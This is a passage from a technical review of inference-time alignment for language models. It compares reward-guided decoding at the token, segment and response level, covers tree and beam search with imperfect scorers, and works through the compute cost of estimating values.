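| | LLaMA-7B, minutes per 100 responses | GPT-4 score | Mistral 7B, minutes per 100 responses | GPT-4 score |
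|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 5.26 | – | 7.05 |
| Best-of-20 | 235 | 5.80 | 237 | 7.45 |
| ARGS | 239 | 5.82 | 244 | 7.57 |
| TreeBoN | 96 | 6.05 | 63 | 7.58 |
| CARDS | 76 | 6.28 | 48 | 7.65 |

Best-of-20 and ARGS took nearly the same time, so their results roughly compare whole-response and token-level scoring at equal compute. Their scores were close. Both segment-level methods scored higher in less than half the time. The times imply that best-of-20 generated its candidates one after another, at about 55 milliseconds per token. Generating them in parallel would take far less time, so these figures overstate the speed advantage of CARDS on hardware that can process the candidates as a batch.

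CARDS did worse in Xie and colleagues' tests, but they set its entropy threshold to 7, the entropy of a choice among about 1,100 equally likely tokens. The base model's entropy would rarely be that high, so CARDS would hardly ever have ended a segment where Li and colleagues intended.

### More candidates for the early blocks

If a response often succeeds or fails in its opening, a search should try more candidates there. AdaSearch, the blockwise search of Quamar and colleagues, divides a 128-token response into four blocks of 32 tokens and distributes 120 candidate blocks among them. The exponential schedule assigns 64, 32, 16 and 8 candidates to the successive blocks, the uniform schedule assigns 30 to each, and the growth schedule reverses the exponential order. Under each schedule, the search generates 3,840 tokens, the same number as best-of-30.

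Quamar and colleagues tested eight models with seven or eight billion parameters on 300 prompts per task. GPT-4.1 chose between the guided response and an unguided one, with no ties allowed. The table shows their results averaged over the eight models.

| Average win rate against unguided text | Best-of-30 | Growth | Uniform | Exponential decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 70.5% | 72.0% | 75.4% | 77.9% |
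| HarmfulQA (harmful questions) | 79.1% | 82.5% | 86.3% | 88.1% |
| IMDb (positive film reviews) | 80.8% | 79.5% | 84.7% | 87.2% |
| GSM8K (256 tokens, blocks of 64) | 55.1% | 56.6% | 62.8% | 67.9% |

Scoring blocks beat scoring whole responses even when the split was equal, and favouring the early blocks added two to five points. Favouring early blocks also helped in beam search on HH-RLHF. Across four models, a beam that narrowed from block to block won 79% to 86% of comparisons, compared with 76% to 83% for a beam of constant width.

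Quamar and colleagues attribute the benefit to the spread of the scores. On 50 HH-RLHF prompts, the variance of the reward among candidates was 46% lower in the second block than in the first, and over 75% lower in the fourth. An extra candidate helps more when the spread is wider, but this argument supports only a mild preference for early blocks. If scores are roughly normal and the gains from each block add up, the best number of candidates for a block is roughly proportional to the standard deviation of its scores. A 75% fall in variance halves the standard deviation, so the first block should get about twice as many candidates as the last.

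The exponential schedule gives it eight times as many, which under these assumptions would do slightly worse than an even split. But the schedule did better in the experiments, so the opening probably affects later text in ways that the variance of its own score doesn't capture. For instance, if a response begins with a refusal, the remaining blocks are likely to be harmless too.

The judge's instructions may also explain part of the conflict between Quamar and colleagues' results and those of Xie and colleagues, who found chunks slightly worse than whole responses. On HH-RLHF, Quamar and colleagues told the judge to consider only harmlessness, whereas Xie and colleagues asked about helpfulness as well. Judging only harmlessness limits the claim that small models with AdaSearch match the alignment quality of Llama 405B. The small models won 71% to 85% of comparisons against it, but a cautious,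 unhelpful answer could win such a comparison.

The GSM8K average includes some failures. With the exponential schedule, the guided answer won only 44% of comparisons for Llama 2 7B, 43% for DeepSeek 7B and 20% for Pythia 6.9B. Quamar and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited ability to reason. But each model's guided answers were compared with its own unguided ones, so a search that didn't improve or worsen answers should win about half the time, however weak the model. For DeepSeek 7B, the process reward model's average score rose from 0.11 to 0.31, both with best-of-30 and with decaying schedules, while GPT-4.1 preferred the unguided answers. Finer scoring doesn't help if the reward model prefers worse answers. This one evaluates only steps with explicit markers such as "Step 1", which some models don't write, so its scores may have been inaccurate on those models' answers.

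### Steering only at uncertain tokens

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps token-level guidance but applies it to fewer tokens. Its method, Sparse Inference-time Alignment (SIA), calculates the entropy of the next-token probabilities at every step and uses a learned prefix score to guide the choice of token only when the entropy is above a threshold. Otherwise, it uses the base model alone.

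This can help because how much a score helps or harms depends on the token. Suppose the scorer has a weight of 1 and scores the better of two equally likely tokens two points higher. This raises the better token's share from 50% to 88%. If the base model instead gives a token a 99% probability, perhaps because it is the second half of a word, and the scorer wrongly scores the alternative two points higher, the chance of the wrong token rises from 1% to about 7%. An error at any one of these tokens is unlikely, but most tokens in a response are predictable, so steering all of them would probably damage a long response.

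The quality of the scorer still matters most. Hu and colleagues first compared different scorers by using each one to steer every token. They tested on 100 harmful requests from HEx-PHI and 100 general instructions from AlpacaEval, and rated the results with a separate reward model, where higher scores are better.

| Scorer | Qwen3-1.7B, HEx-PHI | Qwen3-1.7B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3.2 1B, HEx-PHI | Llama 3.2 1B, AlpacaEval |
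|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6.47 | 1.81 | −21.17 | −17.96 |
| Outcome reward model on prefixes (ARGS) | −3.51 | −9.57 | −17.34 | −18.05 |
| Outcome reward model after lookahead (Transfer-Q) | −4.52 | −2.94 | −18.38 | −18.72 |
| Value model, each prefix fitted to the final reward | 12.99 | 3.13 | −6.37 | −12.43 |
| Value model, average over prefixes fitted to the final reward | 16.25 | 5.53 | −3.78 | −8.52 |

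Outcome reward models helped slightly on harmful requests and hurt on general instructions, while both value models helped throughout. The better value model was trained with a new loss, which compares the final reward with the average score across all prefixes of a response. In theory, fitting each prefix separately gives more faithful values, because that is the squared loss of Controlled Decoding, which estimates a prefix's mean reward. The new loss constrains only the average, so for a three-token response with reward 3, prefix scores of 3, 3 and 3 and scores of 0, 0 and 9 both give a loss of zero. Hu and colleagues argue that the new loss gives more faithful values, but its better results must come from how the network learns in practice. They report that the separate fit produced nearly uniform scores, which give the search little basis for choosing between candidates.

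They then varied the share of steered tokens. Choosing which tokens to steer by entropy worked better than choosing them at random, by position or by attention patterns. Steering only the first tokens worked fairly well on harmful requests, consistent with AdaSearch, but less well for helpfulness. For nearly all models, quality peaked when SIA steered between 20% and 80% of tokens, and steering more did not help or made the output worse. The best entropy threshold was usually about 1, roughly the entropy of a choice among three equally likely tokens.

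In most settings, SIA matched best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the computation by steering about 20% of tokens, and matched chunk-level search with a quarter to a half of the computation by steering 20% to 40%. All the methods used the same value model. This keeps the scorer constant but may put best-of-8 at a disadvantage, because the value model was trained from a full reward model that could have scored complete responses directly. The reward model used for evaluation also belongs to the same Skywork family as the one that supplied the training rewards, so the two may share errors. A check with GPT-4o in some settings showed the same trends.

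The method also worked when a value model with four billion parameters guided the larger Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The best results then often came from steering a smaller share of tokens than when the two models were the same size. Token-level and whole-response scoring also combine well. Best-of-N over responses steered by SIA matched the quality of ordinary best-of-N with a third to a sixth as many runs of the language model.

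### Matching the granularity to the scorer

With an ordinary outcome reward model, it is safest to score complete responses, or segments that end at a sentence or another natural boundary. Chunks of about 30 tokens can also work, especially when the opening of the response largely decides the outcome, as with harmful requests. Scoring every token with such a model is hard to recommend because it did worst in Xie and colleagues' comparison and lowered quality on general instructions in Hu and colleagues' tests, although it tied with best-of-20 in Li and colleagues' timings.

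Training on prefixes makes token-level scoring more useful, but not every model called a "process reward model" delivers that benefit. SP-PRM barely improved token-level search, and PARGS beat best-of-10 on summaries but trailed it on two other tasks. The value models of Hu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for token-level decisions, but even they worked best when the search left many tokens unchanged.

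The number of candidates may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Token-level steering beat best-of-8 and blocks beat best-of-30, but chunks lost to best-of-64, which is the pattern in the four-block example. But these studies also used different scorers, judges and tasks. A proper test would keep all of these fixed, vary only the granularity and N, and measure the scorer's accuracy on the prefixes that each search produces. None of the four papers does this, so we can't tell from their results how accurate a scorer must be before finer scoring helps.

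There is even less evidence for large models. Most of these comparisons use base models with at most eight billion parameters, and the largest has 14 billion. Xu and colleagues' experiments with GenARM go up to 70 billion, but whether GenARM beat best-of-16 at that size depended on the correction for response length. A stronger base model makes fewer early mistakes for fine-grained scoring to fix, but it also tends to write longer responses, in which an early mistake wastes more text. These effects oppose each other, so results from small models are a poor guide to the best granularity for large ones.

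## The accuracy that tree and beam search need

Unlike best-of-N, ordinary beam search discards low-scoring candidates before they are complete. One inaccurate score can therefore remove the only path to a good response, and accurate scores later can't bring it back. VGB can undo such a mistake by deleting tokens.

### Surviving every pruning step

Suppose that at each of five steps a search has four candidates, exactly one of which can still lead to a good response. The scorer ranks that candidate above each of the other three with probability a, independently. If the search keeps only the top candidate, it keeps the good one with probability a³ at each step and a¹⁵ across all five. If it keeps the top two, it loses the good one only when at least two others outscore it, so the probability of keeping it at each step is a³ + 3a²(1 − a).

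| Pairwise accuracy | One choice among four finished responses | Five steps, keeping one | Five steps, keeping two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 3.5% | 58% |
| 90% | 73% | 21% | 87% |
| 95% | 86% | 46% | 96% |
| 99% | 97% | 86% | 99.9% |

With 90% accuracy, a search that keeps one candidate loses the good path almost four times in five. Keeping two reduces the loss to 13%, although the search must still choose between them at the end. The column for finished responses makes best-of-N look better than it is, because it assumes that one of the four responses is good. Search is used because that assumption is often false when every step can go wrong.

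Real scoring errors are rarely independent. A scorer that underrates an unusual solution method at one step will probably underrate it at every step, so a path that survives the first cut is more likely than average to survive the next. Many problems also have several good paths. For both reasons, a good path is more likely to survive than in the table, which shows how errors multiply but doesn't predict the performance of any real search.

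### A simulated scorer with adjustable accuracy

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, ran an early controlled experiment on this question. They used CodeLlama-13B, an open model for writing code, on three sets of problems. For Spider (400 examples) and Bird (300), the model had to write an SQL database query that answers a question written in English. For GSM8K (500 word problems), it had to write a short Python program that computes the answer.

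They compared three ways of using a scorer:

- **Re-ranking** samples five complete programs and returns the one with the highest score, which is best-of-5.
- **Iterative correction** asks the model to revise its best program for up to ten rounds, stopping early if the score passes 0.99 or fails to improve three times in a row.
- **Tree search** builds a program one SQL clause or one line of Python at a time. It extends the partial program with the highest score, lets the model complete each extension, and gives each new step the highest score among its completions.

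To control the scorer's accuracy, Chen and colleagues simulated it using the true answers. For Python, the true score s is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For SQL, s measures how closely the first five rows of the query's result match the correct ones. The simulated scorer returns s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise.

Re-ranking improved steadily as τ rose. Tree search did worse than both other methods at every τ up to 0.8, then improved sharply and overtook them at about 0.9. Iterative correction usually did no better than re-ranking until τ reached 1. On the SQL tasks, all three methods needed a τ of around 0.8 to beat greedy decoding, which uses no scorer.

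### Why 90% is not a general threshold

When the simulated scorer errs on a Python program, it gives a wrong program full marks or a correct one none. Given one correct and one wrong program at τ = 0.9, it orders them correctly 81% of the time, ties them 18% and reverses them 1%. Counting ties as half gives a pairwise accuracy of 90%, but a real scorer with the same accuracy would seldom tie and would reverse about 10% of pairs. For SQL, inverting a score of 0.5 leaves it unchanged, so the same τ distorts the scores of partly correct queries less.

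This tree search is also especially vulnerable to inflated scores because it takes the maximum over completions. If all five completions of a step are wrong, the step still gets the top score when the scorer inverts at least one of their scores. The probability of this is 1 − τ⁵, which is 67% at τ = 0.8 and 41% at τ = 0.9. A search that averaged the completions' scores would be less sensitive to a single inverted score and might have a different threshold.

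The comparison isn't matched for the number of programs either. Re-ranking chose among five programs, while tree search generated many more in its simulations. With a perfect scorer, extra candidates can only help re-ranking, so some of tree search's lead at high accuracy may come from generating more programs.

Even tree search's lead over re-ranking at τ = 1 was statistically significant only on Spider, where it solved 76.2% of the problems and re-ranking solved 71.0%. On Bird the figures were 29.3% and 27.0%, which was not a significant difference. The difference on GSM8K wasn't significant either, partly because tree search was so slow that Chen and colleagues ran it on only 100 problems.

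Tied scores help explain the Bird result. Iterative correction solved 25 Bird problems that tree search missed, and in 12 of them tree search had chosen the wrong partial query from several with equal scores. Early in a search, before any completion is correct, every step may score zero, so even a scorer that is perfectly accurate on finished programs may give no help with the first choices.

Chen and colleagues also tested real language models as scorers. They asked the model whether a program was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. In the improved versions, they gave the scorer the result of running the program and assigned zero to any program that failed to run.

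| Scorer | Spider: pairwise accuracy | Spider: re-ranking | Spider: tree search | Bird: pairwise accuracy | Bird: re-ranking | Bird: tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 57.5% | 55.5% | 49.4% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0% | 58.3% | 56.2% | 64.3% | 18.0% | 14.0% |
| CodeLlama-13B with results | 83.6% | 65.5% | 62.5% | 79.6% | 21.0% | 22.7% |
| Fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B with results | 88.5% | 70.3% | 67.5% | 85.1% | 23.7% | 21.7% |
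| GPT-3.5 Turbo with results | 90.0% | 67.0% | 66.0% | 89.2% | 22.3% | 22.7% |

With access to program results, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached the supposed threshold on Spider and nearly reached it on Bird, yet tree search brought no meaningful gain on either. The accuracy figures come from programs sampled for re-ranking, and the programs that come up during a search may be harder to judge. Pairwise accuracy also does not exactly predict re-ranking performance, since the fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B re-ranked better than GPT-3.5 Turbo on both tasks despite ordering fewer pairs correctly. GPT-4 Turbo ordered 93.8% of GSM8K pairs correctly without seeing any results, but Chen and colleagues considered it too expensive for the search experiments.

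They then examined Spider problems that, with the fine-tuned scorer, re-ranking solved and tree search missed. In 17 of the 28 problems, the scorer had rated a wrong program above a correct one. In the other 11, the search stopped before it found a correct program. Their tree search keeps unexpanded partial programs in memory and could return to them, but a high score for a wrong partial program usually kept the search on that path until it had a complete answer.

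### Falling behind repeated sampling

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025, a different group from the one that proposed caution) examines how beam search performs as the beam size b grows. The search keeps b partial solutions, writes eight possible next steps for each and keeps the best b of the results. The paper compares this with drawing b complete solutions independently. It measures coverage, which here, unlike earlier, means the share of problems for which at least one of the b final solutions is correct.

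They tested Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B with a value model, which estimates the probability of reaching the right answer, and a process reward model, which judges each step.

On GSM8K, search with the process reward model led repeated sampling by over 20 points when b was 1. By b = 16 it had fallen behind, and at b = 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, search trailed at b = 32 by about 20 points with the value model and nearly 30 with the process reward model. The next table shows search's coverage minus repeated sampling's for DeepSeekMath 7B, by MATH problem difficulty. For the last column, Yu and colleagues left Level 5 problems out of the training data.

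| Scorer and number of paths | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, unseen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, b = 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Value model, b = 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Process reward model, b = 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Process reward model, b = 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

With many paths, search generally lost more coverage on harder problems, where correct solutions are rare and search was meant to help most. This happened even though the comparison favours search, which generates about eight times as much text as repeated sampling for the same b. At b = 1, search's lead is therefore over a single sample, although repeated sampling could have produced about eight samples with the same amount of text.

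Coverage, however, favours repeated sampling. A correct solution among 32 is useful only to someone who can recognise it, for instance with a proof checker or software tests. Without such a check, a reward model has to choose the final answer, with the same risk of reward hacking as in best-of-N. These results therefore don't show that beam search would return worse final answers at b = 32.

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues took searches with the value model and b = 8, completed each partial solution several times (4 for GSM8K, 16 for MATH), and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failures, depending on the model and problem set, the search generated valid partial solutions but pruned them all. In the rest, it never generated a valid step. Repeated sampling is less vulnerable to this because its samples are independent, whereas one pruning mistake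 can remove every valid path from a beam.

Yu and colleagues generated up to 256 candidate first steps. As the number of candidates grew, more problems had at least one valid step, but the scorer's success at keeping a valid step rose only slightly, levelled off or fell.

They tried two ways of relying less on the scorer, measuring how much more often a selection step kept a valid path:

1. **Random selection weighted by score.** The search draws candidates with probability proportional to exp(score/T) instead of keeping the top eight of 64. With T = 10, this improved selection by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on unseen Level 5 problems.
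2. **One rollout.** The base model completes each partial solution once, and the value model scores the finished solution. Using only this score improved selection by 1.8, 1.7 and 2.5 points on the same three sets.

The first result counts against the scorer, because almost random selection kept a valid path more often than selection by score. Selection was almost random because a value model that predicts probabilities should give scores of roughly 0 to 1, so with T = 10 the best-scored candidate is only about 11% more likely to be drawn than the worst. Random selection has a natural advantage on this measure, though, since eight varied candidates are more likely to include a valid one than eight similar ones. If a fifth of the 64 candidates are valid, eight random picks include at least one about 85% of the time. Yu and colleagues tested single selection steps, so their results don't show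 how much either change would improve a complete search.

### Failure with exact values

Better estimates of the usual value function would not necessarily fix beam search. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which it fails even with exact values. The base model writes H random bits, and the reward depends on them as follows:

- If the first bit is 0 and the second half is all zeros, the reward is 1.
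- If the first bit is 1, the reward is 2^(1 − H/2), whatever follows.
- Otherwise, the reward is 0.

When H = 32, a string that starts with 1 always earns 1/32,768. A string that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last 16 bits are all zeros and 0 otherwise. Random bits meet that condition once in 65,536 attempts on average, so the average reward after a 0 is half the average after a 1. Until the second half begins, every prefix that starts with 1 has a higher value than every prefix that starts with 0. At the halfway point, 32,768 prefixes start with 1, so a beam of that size or smaller discards every path to the full reward.

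Sampling in proportion to the exact values earns an average reward slightly over 1/3, compared with 0.00003 for beam search. It starts with 0 a third of the time, and the values then guide it through the zeros in the second half. The gap is smaller in a second example, which uses the exponentiated rewards of the exact decoding rule. There, the average reward is close to 2/3 for sampling and 1/2 for beam search.

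Beam search fails here because it ranks prefixes by the average reward of their completions. If it ranked them by the reward of their best possible completion, even a beam of one would find the best response. But averaging rollouts doesn't estimate that maximum, and taking the highest score among rollouts, as Chen and colleagues' tree search does, picks up the scorer's overestimates. A developer who wants to prune therefore has to choose between a more robust estimate of the average, which is the wrong quantity for this purpose, and a fragile estimate of the maximum. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that beam search can also beat sampling in other cases, so the example only rules out a general guarantee.

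### Tests with stronger scorers

No later study seems to have repeated Chen and colleagues' sweep of simulated accuracies with stronger models, so there is no direct evidence that the threshold has changed. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested more capable models on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote the solutions, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model, scored them.

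| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, using the score at the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search with four paths | 71.8% to 71.9% |
| Greedy search, best of 6 next steps | 71.6% |
| Greedy search, best of 20 next steps | 71.2% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Best-first search | 46.0% to 48.1% |

No search method beat best-of-8, although the searches generated considerably more text. Greedy search did no better with 20 candidates than with 6, so giving the scorer more candidates did not help. At least one of the eight samples was correct on 79.8% of problems, so a better scorer could raise best-of-8's accuracy by up to about seven points.

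Cinquin and colleagues found that the correlation between scores and final correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. They attribute the lower early correlation to poor scoring of early steps. Part of the difference is unavoidable, because early steps leave more of the outcome open. Their best-ranked tree search method, Monte Carlo tree search, uses only the scores of finished solutions. It repeatedly completes partial solutions and returns to the branches whose completions scored well, so it doesn't need reliable scores for early steps.

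*Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B, using search guided by a process reward model, was about as accurate as Qwen2.5-32B on three mathematics datasets. This result favours search, but a comparison with a larger model can't show whether best-of-N would have helped the smaller one just as much.

Beam search can avoid relying on weak prefix scores by leaving the reward model out of the early decisions. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses a beam search that ranks prefixes by the base model's own probabilities and uses the reward model only to score complete responses. The paper argues that this method can have a provable advantage over best-of-N. It can work only where prefixes that are probable under the base model also tend to lead to good responses.

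The kind of error also matters, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show it. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a search for proofs of olympiad problems that stops as soon as its verifier accepts a proof. Rejecting a valid proof makes the search take longer, but accepting an invalid one ends it with a wrong result. If a verifier accepts 1% of invalid proofs and the search produces 100 of them before a valid one, the search has a 63% chance of stopping at an invalid proof. The system therefore accepts a proof only if all 16 judgements, eight from each of two models, are positive.

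### Preference tasks

The evidence for helpfulness and harmlessness is thinner. In *W2S-AlignTree*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran Monte Carlo tree search on sentiment, summarisation and instruction-following tasks. As in weak-to-strong search, they scored each prefix by the log-ratio of its probabilities under a tuned and an untuned small model. The search favours high-scoring branches but gives rarely visited ones a bonus that grows with the large model's uncertainty, so it can return to a branch that scored low early on. On summarisation, the average reward of Llama 3 8B rose from 1.89 to 2.19. This shows that tree search can help on a preference task, but a gain with one scorer can't show how accurate the scorer had to be.

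The 90% figure can't apply literally to such tasks. The reward models in ARGS and Controlled Decoding matched at most 75% of the human labels on HH-RLHF. Yet AdaSearch, with a different reward model, beat best-of-30 on prompts from that dataset, at least when the judge considered only harmlessness. AdaSearch made only four selections per response, so it had few chances to discard a good path.

Pruning mistakes can also do more harm in mathematics and SQL, where one wrong step usually ruins the answer and a problem may have few correct solutions. A helpful reply to a request for advice can take many forms, so if the search prunes the best opening, the next best may lead to a reply that is nearly as good. Pruning may therefore need less accuracy when the aim is helpfulness. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), nevertheless finds tree search most effective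 where a program can verify the final answer, with only marginal gains in open-ended writing. The 10% to 40% gains it reports for verifiable tasks are relative to greedy decoding, a weaker baseline than best-of-N.

As in the checkable tasks, a beam search for a helpful reply can't recover a pruned prefix. The size of the harm doesn't carry over, though, because Chen and colleagues' Python scores and Yu and colleagues' coverage count all wrong answers as equally bad, whereas a dangerous reply is a very different failure from an unhelpful one. A search could rarely lose the best reply and still occasionally keep a harmful one that the scorer overrates, and accuracy on mathematics problems can't be used to estimate how often that would happen.

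## What accurate estimates cost

Accurate scores require training data, and computing time both to train the scorer and to run it during decoding. The data must come from human preference labels or from responses that a base model writes and a reward model scores. A developer collects the data and trains the scorer only once per scorer, although a value function trained on one base model's completions may need new data for another. Scoring during decoding is repeated for every response, so in heavy use it soon costs more than the data and training combined.

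### Estimating a value from rollouts

The most direct way to estimate the value of a prefix is to sample completions of it, called rollouts, and average the results. If answers are either right or wrong, the value depends on p, the probability that the base model completes the prefix correctly. The share of m rollouts that succeed has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error:

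√( (1 − p) / (p · m) )

Estimating a prefix's success probability p with a relative standard error of 10% takes 100 rollouts when p = 0.5 and 9,900 when p = 0.01. With only 100 rollouts at p = 0.01, there is a 37% chance that all of them fail, and the resulting estimate of zero would wrongly rule the prefix out. Accurate estimates therefore take the most rollouts on hard problems, where the base model most needs guidance.

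Graded rewards can make the value even harder to estimate, because the exact value is an average of exp(r/β). Suppose the rewards of a prefix's completions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Reducing the error to 10% then takes about 170 rollouts at β = 1, 5,400 at β = 0.5 and 810,000 at β = 1/3. When β is small, a few rare and very good completions account for most of the average, and a small sample usually misses them.

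Doing this at every token would take an impractical amount of computation. A 128-token response with ten candidates per token and 100 rollouts per candidate would require generating about 8.1 million tokens, as many as best-of-63,500 sampling. Hu and colleagues describe even Transfer-Q's 20-token lookahead as computationally expensive and highly variable.

A trained value function, such as the one in Controlled Decoding, needs fewer rollouts per prefix because it generalises between similar prefixes. If 9,900 similar prefixes each succeed 1% of the time and the network assigns them all the same value, one rollout from each gives the same 10% relative error as 9,900 rollouts from a single prefix.

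The drawback is fitting error. Suppose half of those prefixes succeed 0.5% of the time and the other half 1.5%. The shared estimate of 1% is double the true rate for the first half and a third too low for the second. More rollouts won't help unless the network learns to distinguish the two groups.

Fitting error can also do more harm than rollout noise of the same size. It can bias every choice in the same direction, as the estimate that favoured the letter a did, whereas the error from fresh rollouts is different each time.

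### Training data and training time

PARGS needs no new labels because it copies existing preference labels onto truncated responses. Rashid and colleagues tested how many truncated pairs it needs on the TL;DR summarisation task. They trained on four RTX 6000 GPUs and measured each training set's size relative to the original dataset of complete pairs.

| Truncated pairs, relative to the original dataset | Average reward ± standard error | Training time |
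|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.64 ± 0.22 | about 1 hour |
| 1.5× | 2.32 ± 0.19 | about 1.5 hours |
| 2× | 2.36 ± 0.20 | about 2 hours |
| 3× | 2.23 ± 0.20 | about 3 hours |

The smallest set barely improved on ARGS, which scored 1.57 without truncated pairs. Using 50% more data raised the reward by 0.68, more than twice the standard error of the difference if the two averages are independent. Differences beyond that point are well within the margin of error. Rashid and colleagues chose 2× for summaries and 1.5× for their other tasks. The scorer was small and had already been trained as a reward model, so building one from scratch would take longer.

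A value function is normally trained on completions from the base model, but Hu and colleagues used existing responses from two public datasets, WildGuardMix and UltraFeedback, and scored them with an eight-billion-parameter reward model. They also used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the rest of the network fixed. These choices reduce the labelling, generation and training required. As with PARGS, however, the scores reflect how responses in the data tend to end rather than how the base model would end them.

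Training a scorer also takes fewer computing resources than retraining a language model of the same size. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* that training a reward model requires running only that model. DPO also runs a frozen copy of the language model alongside the one being trained, and PPO needs that copy and a critic, a network that estimates future reward.

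### The decoding cost of PARGS

Processing one token takes a transformer roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. For each token of the response, PARGS runs the base model once and the reward model on ten candidates. If the base model has N_LM parameters and the reward model N_RM, not counting their embedding tables, the cost per token is

2 · N_LM + 10 · 2 · N_RM

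and the overhead, relative to the base model alone, is 10 · N_RM / N_LM. The DeBERTa reward model has about 0.3 billion such parameters, compared with 0.7 billion for GPT2-large and 6.4 billion for Llama 2 7B. This gives the overheads that Rashid and colleagues report, 4.3 times for GPT2-large and 0.47 times for Llama 2 7B. They put the overhead of best-of-10 at 9 times for any base model, since it generates nine additional responses.

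The figure for best-of-10 excludes scoring. Running the ten complete responses through the reward model adds the same 4.3 or 0.47, bringing the overhead to 13.3 or 9.5.

The figures for PARGS omit a much larger amount of computation. They count one token of reward model computation per candidate, which assumes that the reward model has stored its results for the prompt and the prefix. A model that reads from left to right can reuse stored results, because a new token doesn't change its results for earlier ones. DeBERTa reads in both directions, so a new token can change its results for the whole text, and it has to process everything again for each candidate. Rashid and colleagues take their formula from Haikang Deng and Colin Raffel, whose reward model reads in only one direction.

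With a 100-token prompt and a 128-token response, DeBERTa must process about 165 tokens per candidate on average. This raises the overhead from 0.47 to about 77 times for Llama 2 7B and from 4.3 to about 700 times for GPT2-large. On HH dialogue, best-of-10 earned a higher reward than PARGS and would also need far less computation. The stated formula suits the UltraFeedback experiment because its reward model, Phi-1.5, reads from left to right, and the formula gives an overhead of just under 2 there.

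These are counts of arithmetic operations. Running time rises less steeply because a GPU can process all 165 tokens of a short text at once but has to generate 165 tokens one after another.

### Computation and waiting time

Li and colleagues counted how many times each method ran the two models per response in the same HH-RLHF experiment they timed. Both models had seven billion parameters. The last column is the measured time divided by the total number of runs.

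| LLaMA-7B, per response | Base model runs | Reward model runs | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 55 ms |
| ARGS | 128 | 5,120 | 27 ms |
| TreeBoN | 856 | 45 | 64 ms |
| CARDS | 833 | 39 | 52 ms |

CARDS, which accepts or rejects one segment at a time, used a third as many base model runs as best-of-20, but it still generated 6.5 tokens for every token it kept. ARGS made twice as many runs in total as best-of-20 but took almost the same time, because its average run was twice as fast. The number of runs is therefore a poor guide to speed. Generating one token and scoring a complete response also each count as one run, although scoring the response takes far more computation.

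Li and colleagues also tested a version that draws whole responses until one passes the reward target. With LLaMA-7B, it took 4% less time than best-of-20, while CARDS took 68% less. With Mistral 7B, the reductions were 25% and 80%.

Best-of-20 could be faster than CARDS if hardware can generate its candidates in parallel. At 55 milliseconds per token, a 128-token response takes about 7 seconds. Generating 20 in sequence takes 141 seconds, compared with 45 seconds for CARDS, but generating them in parallel would take little more than 7 seconds if a batch of 20 ran as fast as a single response. A real batch would be somewhat slower and would need memory for all 20 responses, but best-of-20 could still finish well before CARDS while doing about three times as much generation.

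Waiting time matters more to a single user with spare hardware. For a company whose GPUs are always busy with other requests, total computation determines the cost, so CARDS would be the better choice. However, CARDS is harder to run in parallel, because a rejected segment puts that response out of step with the others in its batch.

Token-level guidance can score all the candidates for one token in parallel, but it can't choose a token and start on the next until the scorer has finished. Each token therefore takes at least one base model run followed by one scorer run.

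### FaRMA

FaRMA (Faster Reward Model for Alignment), the method in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, uses a reward model with the architecture of a language model. The model processes the prefix once and outputs a score for every possible next token in the vocabulary, so the amount of computation no longer depends on the number of candidates. GenARM's reward model works the same way, but the two methods train their scores differently.

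FaRMA's training alternates between two losses. One is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on complete preference pairs. The other uses prefixes of preferred responses and needs no preference labels:

½ · ( V(x, s) − maxᵥ V(x, s + v) )²

Here V is the scorer's output and v ranges over the whole vocabulary. The loss pulls the score of each prefix towards the score of its best one-token extension. If these two scores are equal at every prefix, each prefix has the score of its best possible completion. Finding the maximum takes only one run of this scorer, while an ordinary reward model would need one run per vocabulary token, or 32,000 runs for Llama 2.

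On TL;DR, Rashid and colleagues measured an average generation time of 2.99 seconds for FaRMA and 19.4 seconds for conventional token-level guidance, making FaRMA about 6.5 times as fast. We would expect most of this speed-up because FaRMA needs fewer model runs. If the scorer is as large as the base model, conventional guidance with ten candidates takes 11 runs per token, including the base model's own, while FaRMA takes two. FaRMA's two models also read the same prefix, so they could run at the same time on separate hardware. Rashid and colleagues report that FaRMA's output was more diverse than that of earlier methods and competitive in quality with both token-level guidance and RLHF.

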